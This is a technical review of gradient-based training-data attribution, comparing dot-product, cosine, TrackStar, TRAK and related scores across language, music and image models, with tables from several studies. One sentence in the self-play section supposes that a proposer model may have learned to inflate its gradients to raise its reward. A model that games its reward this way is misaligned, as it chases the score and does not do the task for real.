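$$\delta_k = -\varepsilon \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \eta\,(I - \eta H)^j g_z$$

After one step this is $-\varepsilon\eta\, g_z$, and the effect on the query is proportional to Grad-Dot. As $k$ grows, the sum, which is a geometric series, converges to $H^{-1}$ if the learning rate is small enough, and the effect approaches the influence function. Take a learning rate of 0.001 and two directions with curvatures 1 and 100. If $z$'s gradient is equally large in both, the first step moves the model equally far along each. After 1,000 steps, the model has moved 63 times as far along the flat direction as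 along the steep one, and the ratio eventually reaches 100. In this bowl, Grad-Dot therefore correctly predicts the effect of a single step, and the influence function that of training to convergence. Real networks are not bowls of constant curvature, which may be why influence functions were never very accurate.

However, all the methods' scores matched the effect of further training much less closely on CIFAR-10 and the film reviews than on the tabular datasets, and most users care mainly about images and text. When Wei and colleagues compared the scores with retraining from scratch on two of the tabular datasets, the correlation was close to zero. A score that predicts the effect of further training may therefore not predict what happens when an engineer deletes flagged examples and retrains. Deleting many examples at once might give a clearer signal, but Wei and colleagues tested only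 single deletions.

### Passages that state a fact and passages that change a prediction

If a score should predict the effect of training, a relevant example is not necessarily an influential one. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, measured how much relevance and influence differ. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and gave it 5,415 prompts about facts, such as which country a certain college is in. For each fact, they used several methods to search all of C4 for the passages that best supported the answer.

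Two of the methods compare texts without using gradients. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the prompt and answer, giving rare words more weight, and Gecko is a neural text encoder. The other three methods divide each gradient entry by its typical size during training, then compare the resulting gradients. One uses the dot product and another uses the cosine. The third, Chang and colleagues' TrackStar, uses the cosine with a further curvature correction, which also suppresses gradient components that the test prompts share.

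Chang and colleagues judged each method by the relevance and influence of the passages it retrieved. They measured relevance by mean reciprocal rank. For each fact, a method gets 1 if its top passage states the fact, 1/2 if the first such passage is second, and so on, and these scores are averaged over facts. They measured influence by training the finished model for one step on each of the top ten passages separately, then averaging how much the probability of the answer changed.

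| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | +0.04% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | +2.11% |

BM25 was twice as good as TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, yet TrackStar's passages changed the prediction two and a half times as much. TrackStar's choices also had a larger effect in a search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, raising the answer's probability by 0.90 per cent, compared with 0.52 per cent for sentences already labelled as stating the fact.

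Some of the influential passages make sense on reflection. A passage that gave a Dutch writer's birthplace as Amsterdam could help the model guess the writer's native language. When the model wrongly answered that "Présent" is an English word, one of the top passages was a web page that repeatedly stated that an entry was available only in English and other languages. Others look like plain errors. For example, the top passage for the city where Cadillac was founded was an advertisement for a podcast about games and comics. With larger models and more training, TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often, so the gap between passages that influence an answer and passages that state the fact may narrow.

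However, taking one training step on a finished model is an incomplete test of influence. The model had already trained on all of C4 twice. A passage from which it learned a fact early on may have little left to add, and would then have a small gradient and a small measured effect. Chang and colleagues suspect that this happens with very common facts. The test identifies the passages that would change the model now, which are not necessarily the ones it learned the answer from.

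The table also gives evidence against keeping gradient size in the score. Normalizing raised the change in probability from 0.04 to 1.95 per cent, even though a test of influence should have favoured the dot product, since it doesn't penalise a passage for disturbing the rest of the model. Chang and colleagues found this surprising and concluded that normalizing removes noise. Without normalizing, the search often returned long, irrelevant passages with large gradients. This may be partly because the straight-line approximation is least reliable for the largest gradients, since they tend to produce the largest steps.

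Testing with only a few candidates can hide such failures. When Chang and colleagues tested TRAK with about 300 candidates per fact, as earlier researchers had done, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401. With all 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences as candidates, it was 0.001.

### Rewarding a model for the score

Predicting the effect of one step is easier than predicting the effect of a whole training run. *CompassPlay* (2026) compares the dot product and the cosine over 200 steps, with data that changes in response to the score. In its self-play setup, one 7-billion-parameter model acts as both a proposer, which invents programming tasks, and a solver, which attempts them. The proposer earns a reward when the solver's gradients on a new task and on a set of reference mathematics problems align.

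The first-order formula implies using the dot product as the reward. *CompassPlay* uses the cosine instead, because a proposer could raise the dot product by inventing tasks with larger gradients that are no better aligned. Training with the dot product gave higher mathematics scores early and in the middle of the run, but the cosine overtook it at around step 160. Over steps 150 to 200, the solver averaged 58.31 per cent on programming benchmarks with the cosine and 55.99 per cent with the dot product. On mathematics, which it never practised, it averaged 48.13 per cent with the cosine and 45.16 per cent with the dot product.

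This was one pair of runs with one random seed. In the main experiment in *CompassPlay*, three runs of the cosine reward with different seeds had a standard deviation of 2.9 points on mathematics, so the 3.0-point lead could easily be luck. The standard deviation on programming was only 0.2 points, which makes the 2.3-point lead harder to attribute to luck, although this comparison estimated gradients more noisily than the main experiment did. Performance with the dot product peaked mid-run and then fell. This could be because the dot product predicts the effect of the next step well but that of the whole run badly, or because the proposer gradually learned to inflate its gradients.

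### What Adam does to the prediction

Adam rescales each entry of the gradient, so a parameter whose gradient is usually large moves less than Grad-Dot implies. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows that under Adam, the first-order effect of training on $z$ is the dot product of the query's gradient with Adam's update for $z$, not with $g_z$. Computing the update requires Adam's running averages of past gradients and their squares, which *LESS* gets from a short warm-up run on a sample of the data.

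Adam also weakens the link between the length of a gradient and the length of a step. Suppose training takes a step on one example alone, with Adam's usual settings. Leaving aside the learning rate and the momentum from earlier steps, a gradient entry $g$ moves its parameter by about

$$\frac{0.1\, g}{\sqrt{0.999\, v + 0.001\, g^2}}$$

where $v$ is the running average of the entry's square. When $g$ has its typical size, $\sqrt{v}$, this comes to 0.1. When $g$ is 100 times larger, it comes to about 3.0, which is 30 times as much and not 100, and no gradient can push it beyond 3.2. Very long gradients still move the model further, but by much less than the dot product implies. Chang and colleagues used Adafactor, an optimizer that rescales gradients in a similar way, which may be part of the reason the cosine did so well in their one-step test.

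Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, measured the effect of this mismatch by taking single Adam steps on individual examples and recording the change in a validation loss. Scores calculated for plain gradient descent, as the raw dot product is, had a correlation of 0.84 with those changes, compared with 0.999 for scores that accounted for Adam. The raw dot product is therefore wrong but still informative for one step. In a separate experiment, they retrained a model on many random subsets of its data to estimate each example's average contribution, once with plain gradient descent and once with Adam. The correlation between the two sets of estimates was only 0.06. Random error in the estimates would also lower that figure, so it may exaggerate the difference, but it suggests that an example's value depends heavily on the optimizer.

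The errors grow over longer stretches of training. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) removed an example from a single update, replayed the rest of the run as before, and compared the change in the final loss with two predictions. Both predictions carried the effect forward through the later steps, but one assumed plain gradient descent and the other followed AdamW, the variant of Adam used in training. For GPT-2, a small language model, at the lowest of three learning rates, the rank correlation with the true effects was 0.48 for the gradient descent prediction and 0.84 for the AdamW prediction. For the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the correlations were 0.33 and 0.67.

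Even with the right optimizer, the prediction was less accurate when steps were large. For Llama, the accuracy of the AdamW prediction fell to 0.28 at a learning rate 12 times higher. Accuracy also fell as the number of steps between the removal and the end of training grew. For removals just before the end, the AdamW prediction ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly. This matches the decay that Wei and colleagues saw, and it affects how the scores are best used. When Deng and colleagues used them to choose training data for a small digit classifier, looking 25 steps ahead worked best at a learning rate of 0.0001, but looking only 5 steps ahead worked best at 0.01.

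Xia and colleagues derived the correct dot product for Adam but did not use it. They average the loss over an answer's tokens, and they found that longer answers have shorter gradients. The dot product therefore favoured short examples, and models trained on the examples it selected did markedly worse, so they switched to the cosine between the query's gradient and Adam's update. *Form Over Content* reverses the direction when it says that the cosine keeps long answers from dominating. Whether the dot product favours short or long answers can depend on whether the loss is averaged or summed over tokens. If the gradients of an answer's $n$ tokens point in unrelated directions, the length of their average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, while the length of their sum grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. Chang and colleagues used the sum, and their dot product favoured long passages. The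 length of a gradient is therefore evidence of influence only if the score weights tokens in the same way as the training did.

Modelling the training step more faithfully doesn't always select better data, either. *OptiSelect* (Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi, 2026) trained small language models by drawing twice as many examples as needed at each step and favouring those with the best predicted effect on a set of reference tasks. When the models were trained with AdamW, the score designed for AdamW worked best. When they were trained with Muon, a newer optimizer that evens out the update to each weight matrix, AdamW's score again worked best, and even the score based on raw gradients beat the one designed for Muon. Each result comes from a single run, and the Muon score only approximated what Muon does, to save compute, which may explain why it did worse. Scoring also took a lot of compute,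 and ordinary training did better with all five optimizers tested when it could read as many tokens as the selection method had read.

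## The view that scores mostly reflect what all examples share

Sceptics doubt that, gradient length aside, a similarity score mainly reflects the particular pair of examples being compared. Defenders of the cosine and the dot product both assume it does, though they disagree about whether the score should include length. If the gradients of most queries point partly in the same direction, a training example whose gradient also points that way will score highly for nearly all of them. Dividing by the norms can't fix this, because it changes only the lengths of the gradients.

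### Splitting each score into three parts

The most direct evidence comes from music. In *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether attribution scores could help decide how to pay musicians when a model trained on their recordings generates a new piece. Such payments would be hard to justify if the same recordings scored highest for every piece.

They further trained two sizes each of MusicGen and InspireMusic, four models with 0.4 to 3.3 billion trainable parameters, on 30,000 ten-second segments from 10,000 tracks. Each model then generated 480 pieces, five from each of 96 text prompts. Six attribution methods scored every segment against every piece.

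Scores have different ranges for different pieces, so Han and colleagues standardized them. For each piece, they subtracted the mean score over all segments and divided by the standard deviation, which also cancels the norm of the piece's own gradient. They then split the standardized score of segment $i$ for piece $t$ into three parts:

$$z_{it} = z_i^{\text{global}} + z_{i,c(t)}^{\text{group}} + z_{it}^{\text{specific}}$$

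The global part is the segment's average score over all 480 pieces. After subtracting it, they used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the pieces into 12 groups with similar scores. The group part is the average of the remaining scores in the piece's group $c(t)$, and the specific part is what is left after subtracting that average too. For instance, if a segment scores 3.5 and 2.5 for the two pieces in one group and 1 for both pieces in another, its global part is 2, its group parts are +1 and −1, and its specific parts are +0.5, −0.5, 0 and 0.

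Squaring each part, adding up the squares and dividing by the total for the full scores gives its share, and the three shares add up to 1. The global shares were as follows:

| Score | MusicGen-S | MusicGen-L | InspireMusic-Base | InspireMusic-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | 0.106 | 0.131 | 0.360 | 0.403 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.106 | 0.128 | 0.359 | 0.401 |
| TracIn | 0.135 | 0.139 | 0.454 | 0.651 |
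| LoGra | 0.059 | 0.070 | 0.132 | 0.134 |
| FactGraSS | 0.054 | 0.058 | 0.114 | 0.115 |
| TRAK | 0.032 | 0.023 | 0.042 | 0.036 |

LoGra and FactGraSS are influence functions that compress the gradients in different ways. Averaging 480 unrelated sets of scores would give a global share of about 0.002, so every figure in the table is well above chance. Normalizing made almost no difference, as the global shares of Grad-Cos and Grad-Dot are within 0.003 of each other in every model.

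The group share of Grad-Cos was between 0.11 and 0.21, compared with about 0.02 for pieces assigned to groups at random. That baseline is a little too low, because k-means forms groups in a way that makes the share large. TRAK's group shares, between 0.03 and 0.05, may therefore not be far above what clustering would produce from noise.

"Mostly" is too strong for most of these results. The specific part makes up 48 to 72 per cent of the Grad-Cos scores, depending on the model. The global part alone makes up more than half of the score only for TracIn in the larger InspireMusic model.

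### Why normalizing leaves the shared part in place

For Grad-Cos, a line of algebra shows where the global part comes from. Divide the gradient of each generated piece by its norm, and let $d$ be the average of these $T = 480$ unit vectors. This average is the common direction. The average Grad-Cos score of segment $i$ over all the pieces is then

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{g_i \cdot g_t}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_t\|} = \frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|}\cdot d = \|d\|\cos(g_i, d)$$

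The score no longer depends on the segment's own norm, but it still depends on the segment's alignment with the common direction $d$, so a segment that points along $d$ scores well on average.

Han and colleagues ranked all 30,000 segments by global score and compared this ranking with rankings by gradient norm and by alignment with $d$. The rank correlation with the norm was between −0.09 and 0.18 for every method except TracIn, which reached 0.32 and 0.31 in the two InspireMusic models. The correlation with alignment was at least 0.99 for Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos, but Han and colleagues warn that this largely follows from how the two scores are defined, and the algebra confirms this for Grad-Cos. For these two methods, the weak correlation with the norm is the more important result. The alignment correlations are more informative for LoGra, FactGraSS and TRAK, because their formulas reweight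 the gradients. For these three methods, they ranged from 0.42 to 0.71.

The average Grad-Dot score correlated almost perfectly with alignment, even though it includes the segment's gradient norm as a factor. The norms must therefore have varied much less than the alignments. This shows that some examples can score highly for everything without having unusually long gradients. The experiment can't show that long gradients are harmless, because this dataset seems to have had few of them.

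Three of the same researchers had already seen normalization fail. In *ARIA*, Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026) measured how strongly the scores for one query correlate, on average, with the scores for another. In a model of piano music, the correlation was 0.129 for Grad-Dot and 0.123 for Grad-Cos, so normalizing clearly did little to change it. They call such rankings largely independent of the query, which seems too strong for a correlation of 0.12. In a second model, which generates audio in three stages, the Grad-Cos scores in the middle stage correlated at 0.997, so every query got practically the same ranking in that stage.

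### How strong the common direction is

The length of $d$ measures how much the pieces' gradients agree. It would be 1 if they all pointed the same way. It was 0.208 in MusicGen-S, 0.192 in MusicGen-L, 0.290 in InspireMusic-Base and 0.282 in InspireMusic-1.5B. Han and colleagues treat any value above 0 as a sign of a shared direction, but even the average of 480 unrelated unit vectors would have a length of about $1/\sqrt{480}$, or 0.046. The observed lengths are four to six times that.

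Squaring the length turns it into an average cosine. The square is the average of the dot products between all pairs of unit vectors, including each vector's product with itself, which is 1. If $\bar{c}$ is the average cosine between two different pieces, then

$$\|d\|^2 = \frac{1}{T} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{T}\right)\bar{c}$$

For MusicGen-S, $0.208^2$ is 0.043, and solving for $\bar{c}$ gives about 0.04. The other three models give values between 0.03 and 0.08.

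A cosine of 0.04 is not negligible in a space with very many dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in $D$ dimensions averages 0 and has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{D}$. With 8,192 dimensions, the size to which Han and colleagues compress gradients for TRAK, the standard deviation is about 0.011, so 0.04 is nearly four times as large. One random pair might reach 0.04 by luck, but the average over some 115,000 pairs could not. Real gradients are not spread evenly over all their dimensions, so cosines between unrelated examples probably vary more than cosines between random vectors. A sensible baseline for judging a cosine is therefore the average cosine between unrelated examples in the same model, which need not be zero.

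The global share of 0.106 is larger than an average cosine of 0.04 might suggest. If the segments' gradients varied equally in every direction, the common direction would account for about $\|d\|^2$, or 0.043, of the variation in scores. The actual share is two and a half times as large, and in InspireMusic-1.5B it is five times as large. This suggests that the segments' gradients differ from one another more along the common direction than along a typical one.

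The same reasoning can explain TRAK's small shares. Its curvature correction shrinks the directions along which training gradients are large, and the common direction seems to be one of them. TRAK's global share is below $\|d\|^2$ in all four models.

### Whether the shared part has real effects

A score that is high for every query is not necessarily wrong, as Wei and colleagues' experiment with film reviews suggested.

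To test whether the shared part of the music scores reflects real influence, Han and colleagues removed the 3,000 segments with the highest global scores, retrained the model, and compared the result with removing 3,000 random segments. They also removed the top segments for each of the 12 groups and for each of 12 prompts. They measured the effect as the drop in the affected pieces' average log-probability per token. For a group, they counted only the drop beyond that of other groups, and for a prompt, only the drop beyond that of other prompts in its group.

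| Part used to choose the segments | Grad-Dot, MusicGen-S | TRAK, MusicGen-S | Grad-Dot, InspireMusic-Base | TRAK, InspireMusic-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 0.0018 | 0.0034 | 0.0149 | 0.0168 |
| Group | 0.0012 | 0.0031 | 0.0061 | 0.0105 |
| Specific | 0.0059 | 0.0072 | 0.0222 | 0.0231 |

The effects are small but consistent. A drop of 0.0018 makes each token about 0.2 per cent less probable, and all 24 averages were drops, across the four models, both methods and all three parts. The global part therefore contains real influence, and is worth keeping when the goal is to learn what a model depends on.

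The size of the global share poorly predicts the size of the effect. In MusicGen-S, the global share of TRAK's scores is less than a third of Grad-Dot's, yet removing TRAK's top global segments did nearly twice as much damage as removing Grad-Dot's. Removing TRAK's choices did more damage in all 12 comparisons. Han and colleagues did not run this test for Grad-Cos.

The groups also partly reflect how the models behave. When the researchers removed the segments that TRAK picked for one group, the model's performance fell most on that group in all 12 cases for MusicGen-S and in 10 of 12 for InspireMusic-Base. It is unclear what the pieces in a group have in common. For Grad-Dot in MusicGen-S, two pieces in the same group had the same genre 10 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent by chance, and groupings based on timbre or harmony matched only slightly better.

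### The earlier evidence about long gradients

The weak correlation with gradient norm seems to contradict Barshan and colleagues, who blamed long gradients for the few examples that score highly everywhere. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), working in computer security, reached a similar conclusion to Barshan and colleagues in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*. They argue that influence scores depend too heavily on training examples with a high loss. In one experiment, they added 150 handwritten zeros to 10,000 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes, trained a classifier on the mixture, and then measured which training images most influenced its classification of other handwritten zeros. The standard scores failed to rank the 150 zeros highly. Normalizing the gradients raised the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) by a factor of up to 25.

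The results could both be right, because the experiments differ in ways that might explain the disagreement, though nobody has tested this directly. Barshan and colleagues studied classifiers, as did Hammoudeh and Lowd. A trained classifier assigns high probability to the correct label on most of its training data, so most gradients are close to zero and the few examples it gets wrong have much larger ones. A music model can rarely predict the next token with high probability, so every segment keeps a substantial loss and the gradient norms are more alike.

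The length of the examples may matter too. Every segment in the music experiment lasts ten seconds and has the same number of tokens for a given model. Web pages vary widely in length, and Chang and colleagues' search of web text often returned long, irrelevant passages when it used the dot product. The models were also trained differently. Han and colleagues briefly adapted large models that other groups had already trained, which may leave fewer extreme examples than training a small network from scratch.

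Part of the disagreement may also come from differences in what the researchers measured. Barshan and colleagues counted the examples at the top of each list, while Han and colleagues correlated rankings of all 30,000 segments. Ten segments with very large gradients could rank at the top for every piece and barely change that correlation.

One language-model experiment suggests that both problems can occur together. Chang and colleagues searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for those that state a given fact, adding corrections to the dot product one at a time. The plain dot product had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.064. Normalizing raised it to 0.266, so length was a serious problem. Adding two standard curvature corrections raised it only to 0.295, and many of the top sentences still resembled the template of the test prompts more than the fact. Suppressing the gradient components that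 the test prompts had in common then raised it to 0.365.

### What gradients share in text

Language-model gradients seem to share several directions tied to the form of the answer, rather than one direction common to all text. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* separates form from subject by putting the same questions into different answer formats. The researchers took five sets of questions, on subjects such as general knowledge, school mathematics and computer code, and wrote each set in seven formats. The formats fall into three classes: two-way judgments such as true or false, a choice of four options, and JSON, a structured data format. The researchers compared the gradients of 64 examples from each of the 35 resulting datasets, in eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters.

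Individual gradients are noisy, which pulls every average cosine towards zero. To correct for this, the researchers divided the average cosine between datasets $A$ and $B$ by $\sqrt{c_A c_B}$, where $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the average cosines within each dataset. For example, average cosines of 0.1 within each dataset and 0.04 between them give a corrected value of 0.4. Corrected values are therefore much larger than raw ones and cannot be compared with them, including the raw 0.04 for MusicGen-S.

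The corrected cosine was near 0.4 for different subjects in the same format class, and near zero for the same questions in different format classes. Pairs of datasets that shared neither subject nor format class averaged −0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.008. If all the gradients shared a common direction, that average would have been clearly positive. In the terms Han and colleagues use for music, the gradients have a strong group part and almost no global part.

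These answers were very short, often a single letter or word, so they contained little besides format. Longer answers might give subject matter more weight. But format also had an effect when researchers selected data for practical use. *Form Over Content* examines the examples that the data-selection method LESS chose for three target tests. Relative to how often each format occurred in the pool, LESS picked single-letter answers 3.7 times as often for a multiple-choice test, and worked solutions 2.4 times as often for a test that calls for step-by-step reasoning. This isn't necessarily a fault in the selection, because matching the format may well help a model do better on the test. But it does undermine the claim that high similarity means two examples call for the same skill.

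*What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) reports a similar pattern in safety data. The harmless training examples whose gradients most resembled those of harmful examples were often lists, bullet points or mathematics questions.

### Centring and curvature correction

The simplest remedy is centring, which means subtracting the common part before comparing. If $u_i$ and $u_t$ are the normalized gradients of a training example and a query, the centred score is

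$$u_i \cdot (u_t - d) = \cos(g_i, g_t) - \|d\|\cos(g_i, d)$$

Centring subtracts an example's average cosine with all queries from its cosine with the query being scored. Suppose one example has a cosine of 0.10 with the query and 0.09 on average, while another has 0.06 with the query and 0.01 on average. Grad-Cos ranks the first example higher, but centring ranks the second higher, by 0.05 to 0.01, because its similarity to this query is further above its average.

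*ARIA* includes a case in which this reverses the result. Han, Panahi and Tatar took the 300 top-ranked tracks for each query and measured how alike they were, compared with random sets of 300. In the stage where Grad-Cos ranked everything the same way, the top tracks were 29.6 standard deviations more alike in timbre than random sets. This figure described one fixed set of tracks that came up for every query, so it doesn't show that the method had found a musical pattern. After the researchers subtracted the single pattern that best accounts for the whole table of scores, a close relative of centring, the new top tracks were 7.6 standard deviations less alike than random sets.

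Centring also subtracts real influence. It finds the examples that matter more to this query than to others, so an example that strongly affects every query may get a low score. In the music experiments, removing the segments with the highest specific scores harmed the targeted prompts more than others, which shows that centred scores can find real effects. But Han and colleagues did not compare centred and uncentred scores on the same prompts, so it is unclear whether centring picks better examples.

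Curvature correction suppresses the shared part less directly. Strengthening TRAK's correction lowered its global share in MusicGen-S from 0.032 to 0.019. In the piano experiment, TRAK's predictions also correlated best with the results of retraining on random subsets of the data, at 0.318, compared with 0.112 for Grad-Cos and 0.089 for Grad-Dot. TRAK averaged over ten models there, which probably accounts for some of its lead.

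But the correction doesn't always work. In the middle stage of *ARIA*'s audio model, TRAK's scores for different queries correlated at 0.991, almost as badly as Grad-Cos's, while LoGra's correlated at only 0.049. In the first stage of the same model, TRAK's scores correlated at 0.076. A method's performance on one model, or even on one part of a model, is therefore weak evidence about its performance on another. Checking the correlation between queries each time is worthwhile and requires only the scores.

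Both remedies also require someone to decide what counts as common. When Han and colleagues grouped the music by genre instead of by clusters of scores, about half of the 50 segments with the highest specific Grad-Cos scores changed. Chang and colleagues tuned their correction to suppress roughly 1,000 of 65,536 gradient components, and they acknowledge that choosing what to suppress is somewhat subjective. For unsafe prompts, the choice could determine whether the method works. Subtracting the average gradient of a broad mixture of prompts might remove the effects of format and leave those of the harmful request. But if the average came from a collection of unsafe prompts, subtracting it would remove whatever those prompts have in common, including anything that marks them as unsafe.

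## Are unusually large gradients noise or a warning sign?

Defenders of Grad-Cos treat gradient size as noise and divide it out. Some researchers who clean training data or screen prompts instead look for unusually large gradients as a warning sign. Both practices can make sense, because gradients can be large for several unrelated reasons, only some of which involve bad examples.

### What makes a gradient large

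The most common cause of unusually large gradients is a high loss. By the chain rule, a per-example gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output, multiplied by the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. Hammoudeh and Lowd prove that for the usual loss functions, and for models with a single output, such as two-class classifiers, a lower loss always means a smaller first factor.

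With more than two classes, a higher loss can come with a shorter residual. If the model gives the right class a probability of 0.5 and one wrong class the other 0.5, the loss is 0.69 and the residual's length is 0.71. If it gives the right class 0.4 and spreads the other 0.6 evenly over 60 wrong classes, the loss rises to 0.92 but the residual's length falls to 0.60.

Wrong labels produce high losses, at least for a while. A model that has learned what dogs look like gives a low probability to the label "cat" on a picture of a dog, so the loss is high and the gradient is large. A big enough network can eventually memorise the wrong label, and then the gradient shrinks. A correctly labelled picture of a very unusual dog can also produce a large gradient that shrinks once the network memorises it, so gradient size alone can't distinguish mislabelled examples from rare ones.

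Repeated text can also cause large gradients. Engineers training large language models have traced many sudden spikes in gradient size to documents that repeat the same few tokens dozens of times. Filtering out documents with 32 or more repeats in a row removed many of the spikes but not all, and text that causes a spike in one run may not cause one after the data is reshuffled. High loss probably isn't the reason, since repeated text is easy to predict. The repeated tokens may have nearly identical gradients, which add up, while the gradients of varied tokens would partly cancel.

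### Short answers

Xia and colleagues used the cosine in LESS because averaging the loss over an answer's tokens gives short answers larger gradients. They trained Llama-2-7B on 5 per cent of a pool of about 270,000 examples, and compared choosing that 5 per cent at random, by the dot product and by the cosine. They tested the resulting models on MMLU (multiple-choice questions), TydiQA (questions in nine languages) and BBH (reasoning problems).

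| | MMLU | TydiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, random choice | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| Score, dot product | 47.3 | 52.3 | 37.4 |
| Score, cosine | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
| Average length of examples, random choice | 105.4 | 105.4 | 105.4 |
| Average length of examples, dot product | 11.3 | 19.7 | 19.0 |
| Average length of examples, cosine | 15.1 | 44.4 | 101.2 |

On BBH, which calls for worked solutions, selecting by dot product yielded very short examples, and the resulting model did worse than one trained on random data. On MMLU, where answers are single letters, selecting by cosine yielded examples almost as short as the dot product's, yet the resulting model scored 2.9 points higher. Dividing by the norm must therefore have helped not only by avoiding short examples but also in some other way.

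Xia and colleagues argue that the fault lies in scoring whole answers when only some of the tokens are useful, not in the first-order formula. They argue that scoring tokens separately would be better, though it took too much computation for large models at the time. Yu and colleagues' later success with the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document supports this.

They also sketch a simple model of the length effect. Suppose each token's gradient is a part $\mu$ that the whole answer shares, plus independent noise with total variance $\sigma^2$. The average over $n$ tokens then has an expected squared length of

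$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar g\|^2 = \|\mu\|^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

If the tokens' gradients were only independent noise, the norm of their average would fall tenfold between an answer of 10 tokens and one of 1,000. Any part the gradients share slows the fall, because averaging doesn't reduce it. Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *In Good GRACEs* that the norm falls roughly as $1/\log n$ for an answer of $n$ tokens, or only threefold over the same range. That fits the idea that the gradients share a direction, although Xia and colleagues doubt that the noise is independent, since neighbouring words are related.

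Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation*, confirm the effect with different training examples. They saved checkpoints every ten steps while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B and found that longer answers consistently tended to have smaller gradient norms on four datasets. Like Xia and colleagues, they responded by normalizing.

Panigrahi and colleagues instead multiply each gradient by the logarithm of the answer's length. This roughly cancels the effect of length but keeps other differences in size, which they wanted to use to choose which of 15 "teacher" models should write the training text for a smaller "student" model. The student's gradients were large when a teacher's text was random or uninformative. But average gradient size alone was a poor guide. On a set of school mathematics problems, it mostly reflected which family a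 teacher belonged to, and it didn't track the student's results when the researchers varied the randomness of a teacher's output. A score that combined gradient size with the spread of gradient directions did better, with a rank correlation of up to 0.86 with the trained student's accuracy.

GradSafe avoids the problem of answer length because it always uses the same reply. The length of the prompt could still affect its gradients.

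### Finding bad training data by gradient size

Self-influence is the influence of a training example on the model's loss on that same example. In the notation used earlier, it is $g_z^\top H^{-1} g_z$. Without the curvature correction, it is the dot product of a gradient with itself:

$$\text{Grad-Dot}(z, z) = \|g_z\|^2$$

The cosine of a gradient with itself is always 1, so normalizing both gradients would remove everything that self-influence measures. High self-influence means that the model's fit to an example depends heavily on having trained on that example, because the rest of the data doesn't support that fit. One would expect this of mislabeled examples, and Garima and colleagues used self-influence to search for them.

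*Outlier Gradient Analysis* (Chhabra, Li and colleagues, 2024) generalises the idea. Its algorithm computes the gradient of every training example, usually for the last layer only, and runs a standard outlier detector on the gradients, which requires no Hessian or query. It then removes a fixed number of the most unusual examples, and the engineer retrains the model on the rest.

Their justification starts from the influence function. The influence of training example $j$ on a validation set is $v \cdot g_j$, where $v$ depends on the validation set and the curvature but not on $j$. They argue that most examples help a trained model, so the harmful ones are a minority and should show up as outliers among the $g_j$.

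This doesn't quite follow, because a minority need not be unusual, but another step strengthens the argument. If training has reached a minimum, the training gradients add up to zero, so the influences $v \cdot g_j$ do too. If one example in ten is harmful and the rest help, the harmful ones must have nine times as much influence on average as the helpful ones. Their gradients should therefore be large, at least along $v$. But a large gradient doesn't imply that an example is harmful, since an unusually helpful example can also have one.

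Chhabra and colleagues tried three detectors. The isolation forest splits the gradients at random values of random coordinates, and counts a gradient as an outlier if a few splits separate it from the others. It can respond to size and direction. The other two use only size, which one measures by the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute entries) and the other by the L2 norm (the ordinary length).

The first experiment used 250 artificial points in two interlocking crescents, 20 of which had the wrong label. The isolation forest correctly classified 96 per cent of the points as mislabelled or not, and the two norms 98 per cent. Influence functions with an exact Hessian scored 90 per cent and most other methods 82 per cent, both below the 92 per cent that flagging nothing would score.

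The norms found more of the wrong labels than the isolation forest did, but when the researchers removed the flagged points and retrained, test accuracy fell from 90 to 87 per cent with the norms and rose to 96 per cent with the isolation forest. Filtering by norm may have removed correctly labelled points near the boundary between the crescents, which have a high loss but help the model learn where the boundary is. The test set had only 100 points, though, so the drop to 87 per cent could be due to chance.

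A larger experiment used CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, two sets of photographs whose labels include real mistakes by crowd workers. The researchers removed 5 per cent of the training images, retrained an image classifier and averaged the results over five runs. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with the share of wrong labels in brackets.

| Method of choosing images to remove | CIFAR-10N (9%) | CIFAR-10N (17%) | CIFAR-10N (40%) | CIFAR-100N (40%) |
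|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 90.87 | 89.17 | 82.27 | 57.36 |
| Low probability for the given label | 91.38 | 90.09 | 83.65 | 60.51 |
| Influence function (LiSSA) | 91.49 | 90.05 | 83.38 | 60.48 |
| Self-influence (LiSSA) | 92.07 | 89.58 | 83.01 | 59.48 |
| L1 norm | 91.86 | 90.66 | 84.20 | 60.32 |
| L2 norm | 92.21 | 90.25 | 82.99 | 61.40 |
| Isolation forest | 91.36 | 90.20 | 83.72 | 60.99 |

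One of the two norms came first in every column, so gradient size carries information about bad labels. But computing gradients may not be necessary to get that information. Removing the images whose given labels have the lowest probability under the model requires only the model's output, and on average over the four columns it was within 0.4 points of the best norm. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the loss. The isolation forest, which can also use gradient direction, did slightly worse than the norms on average.

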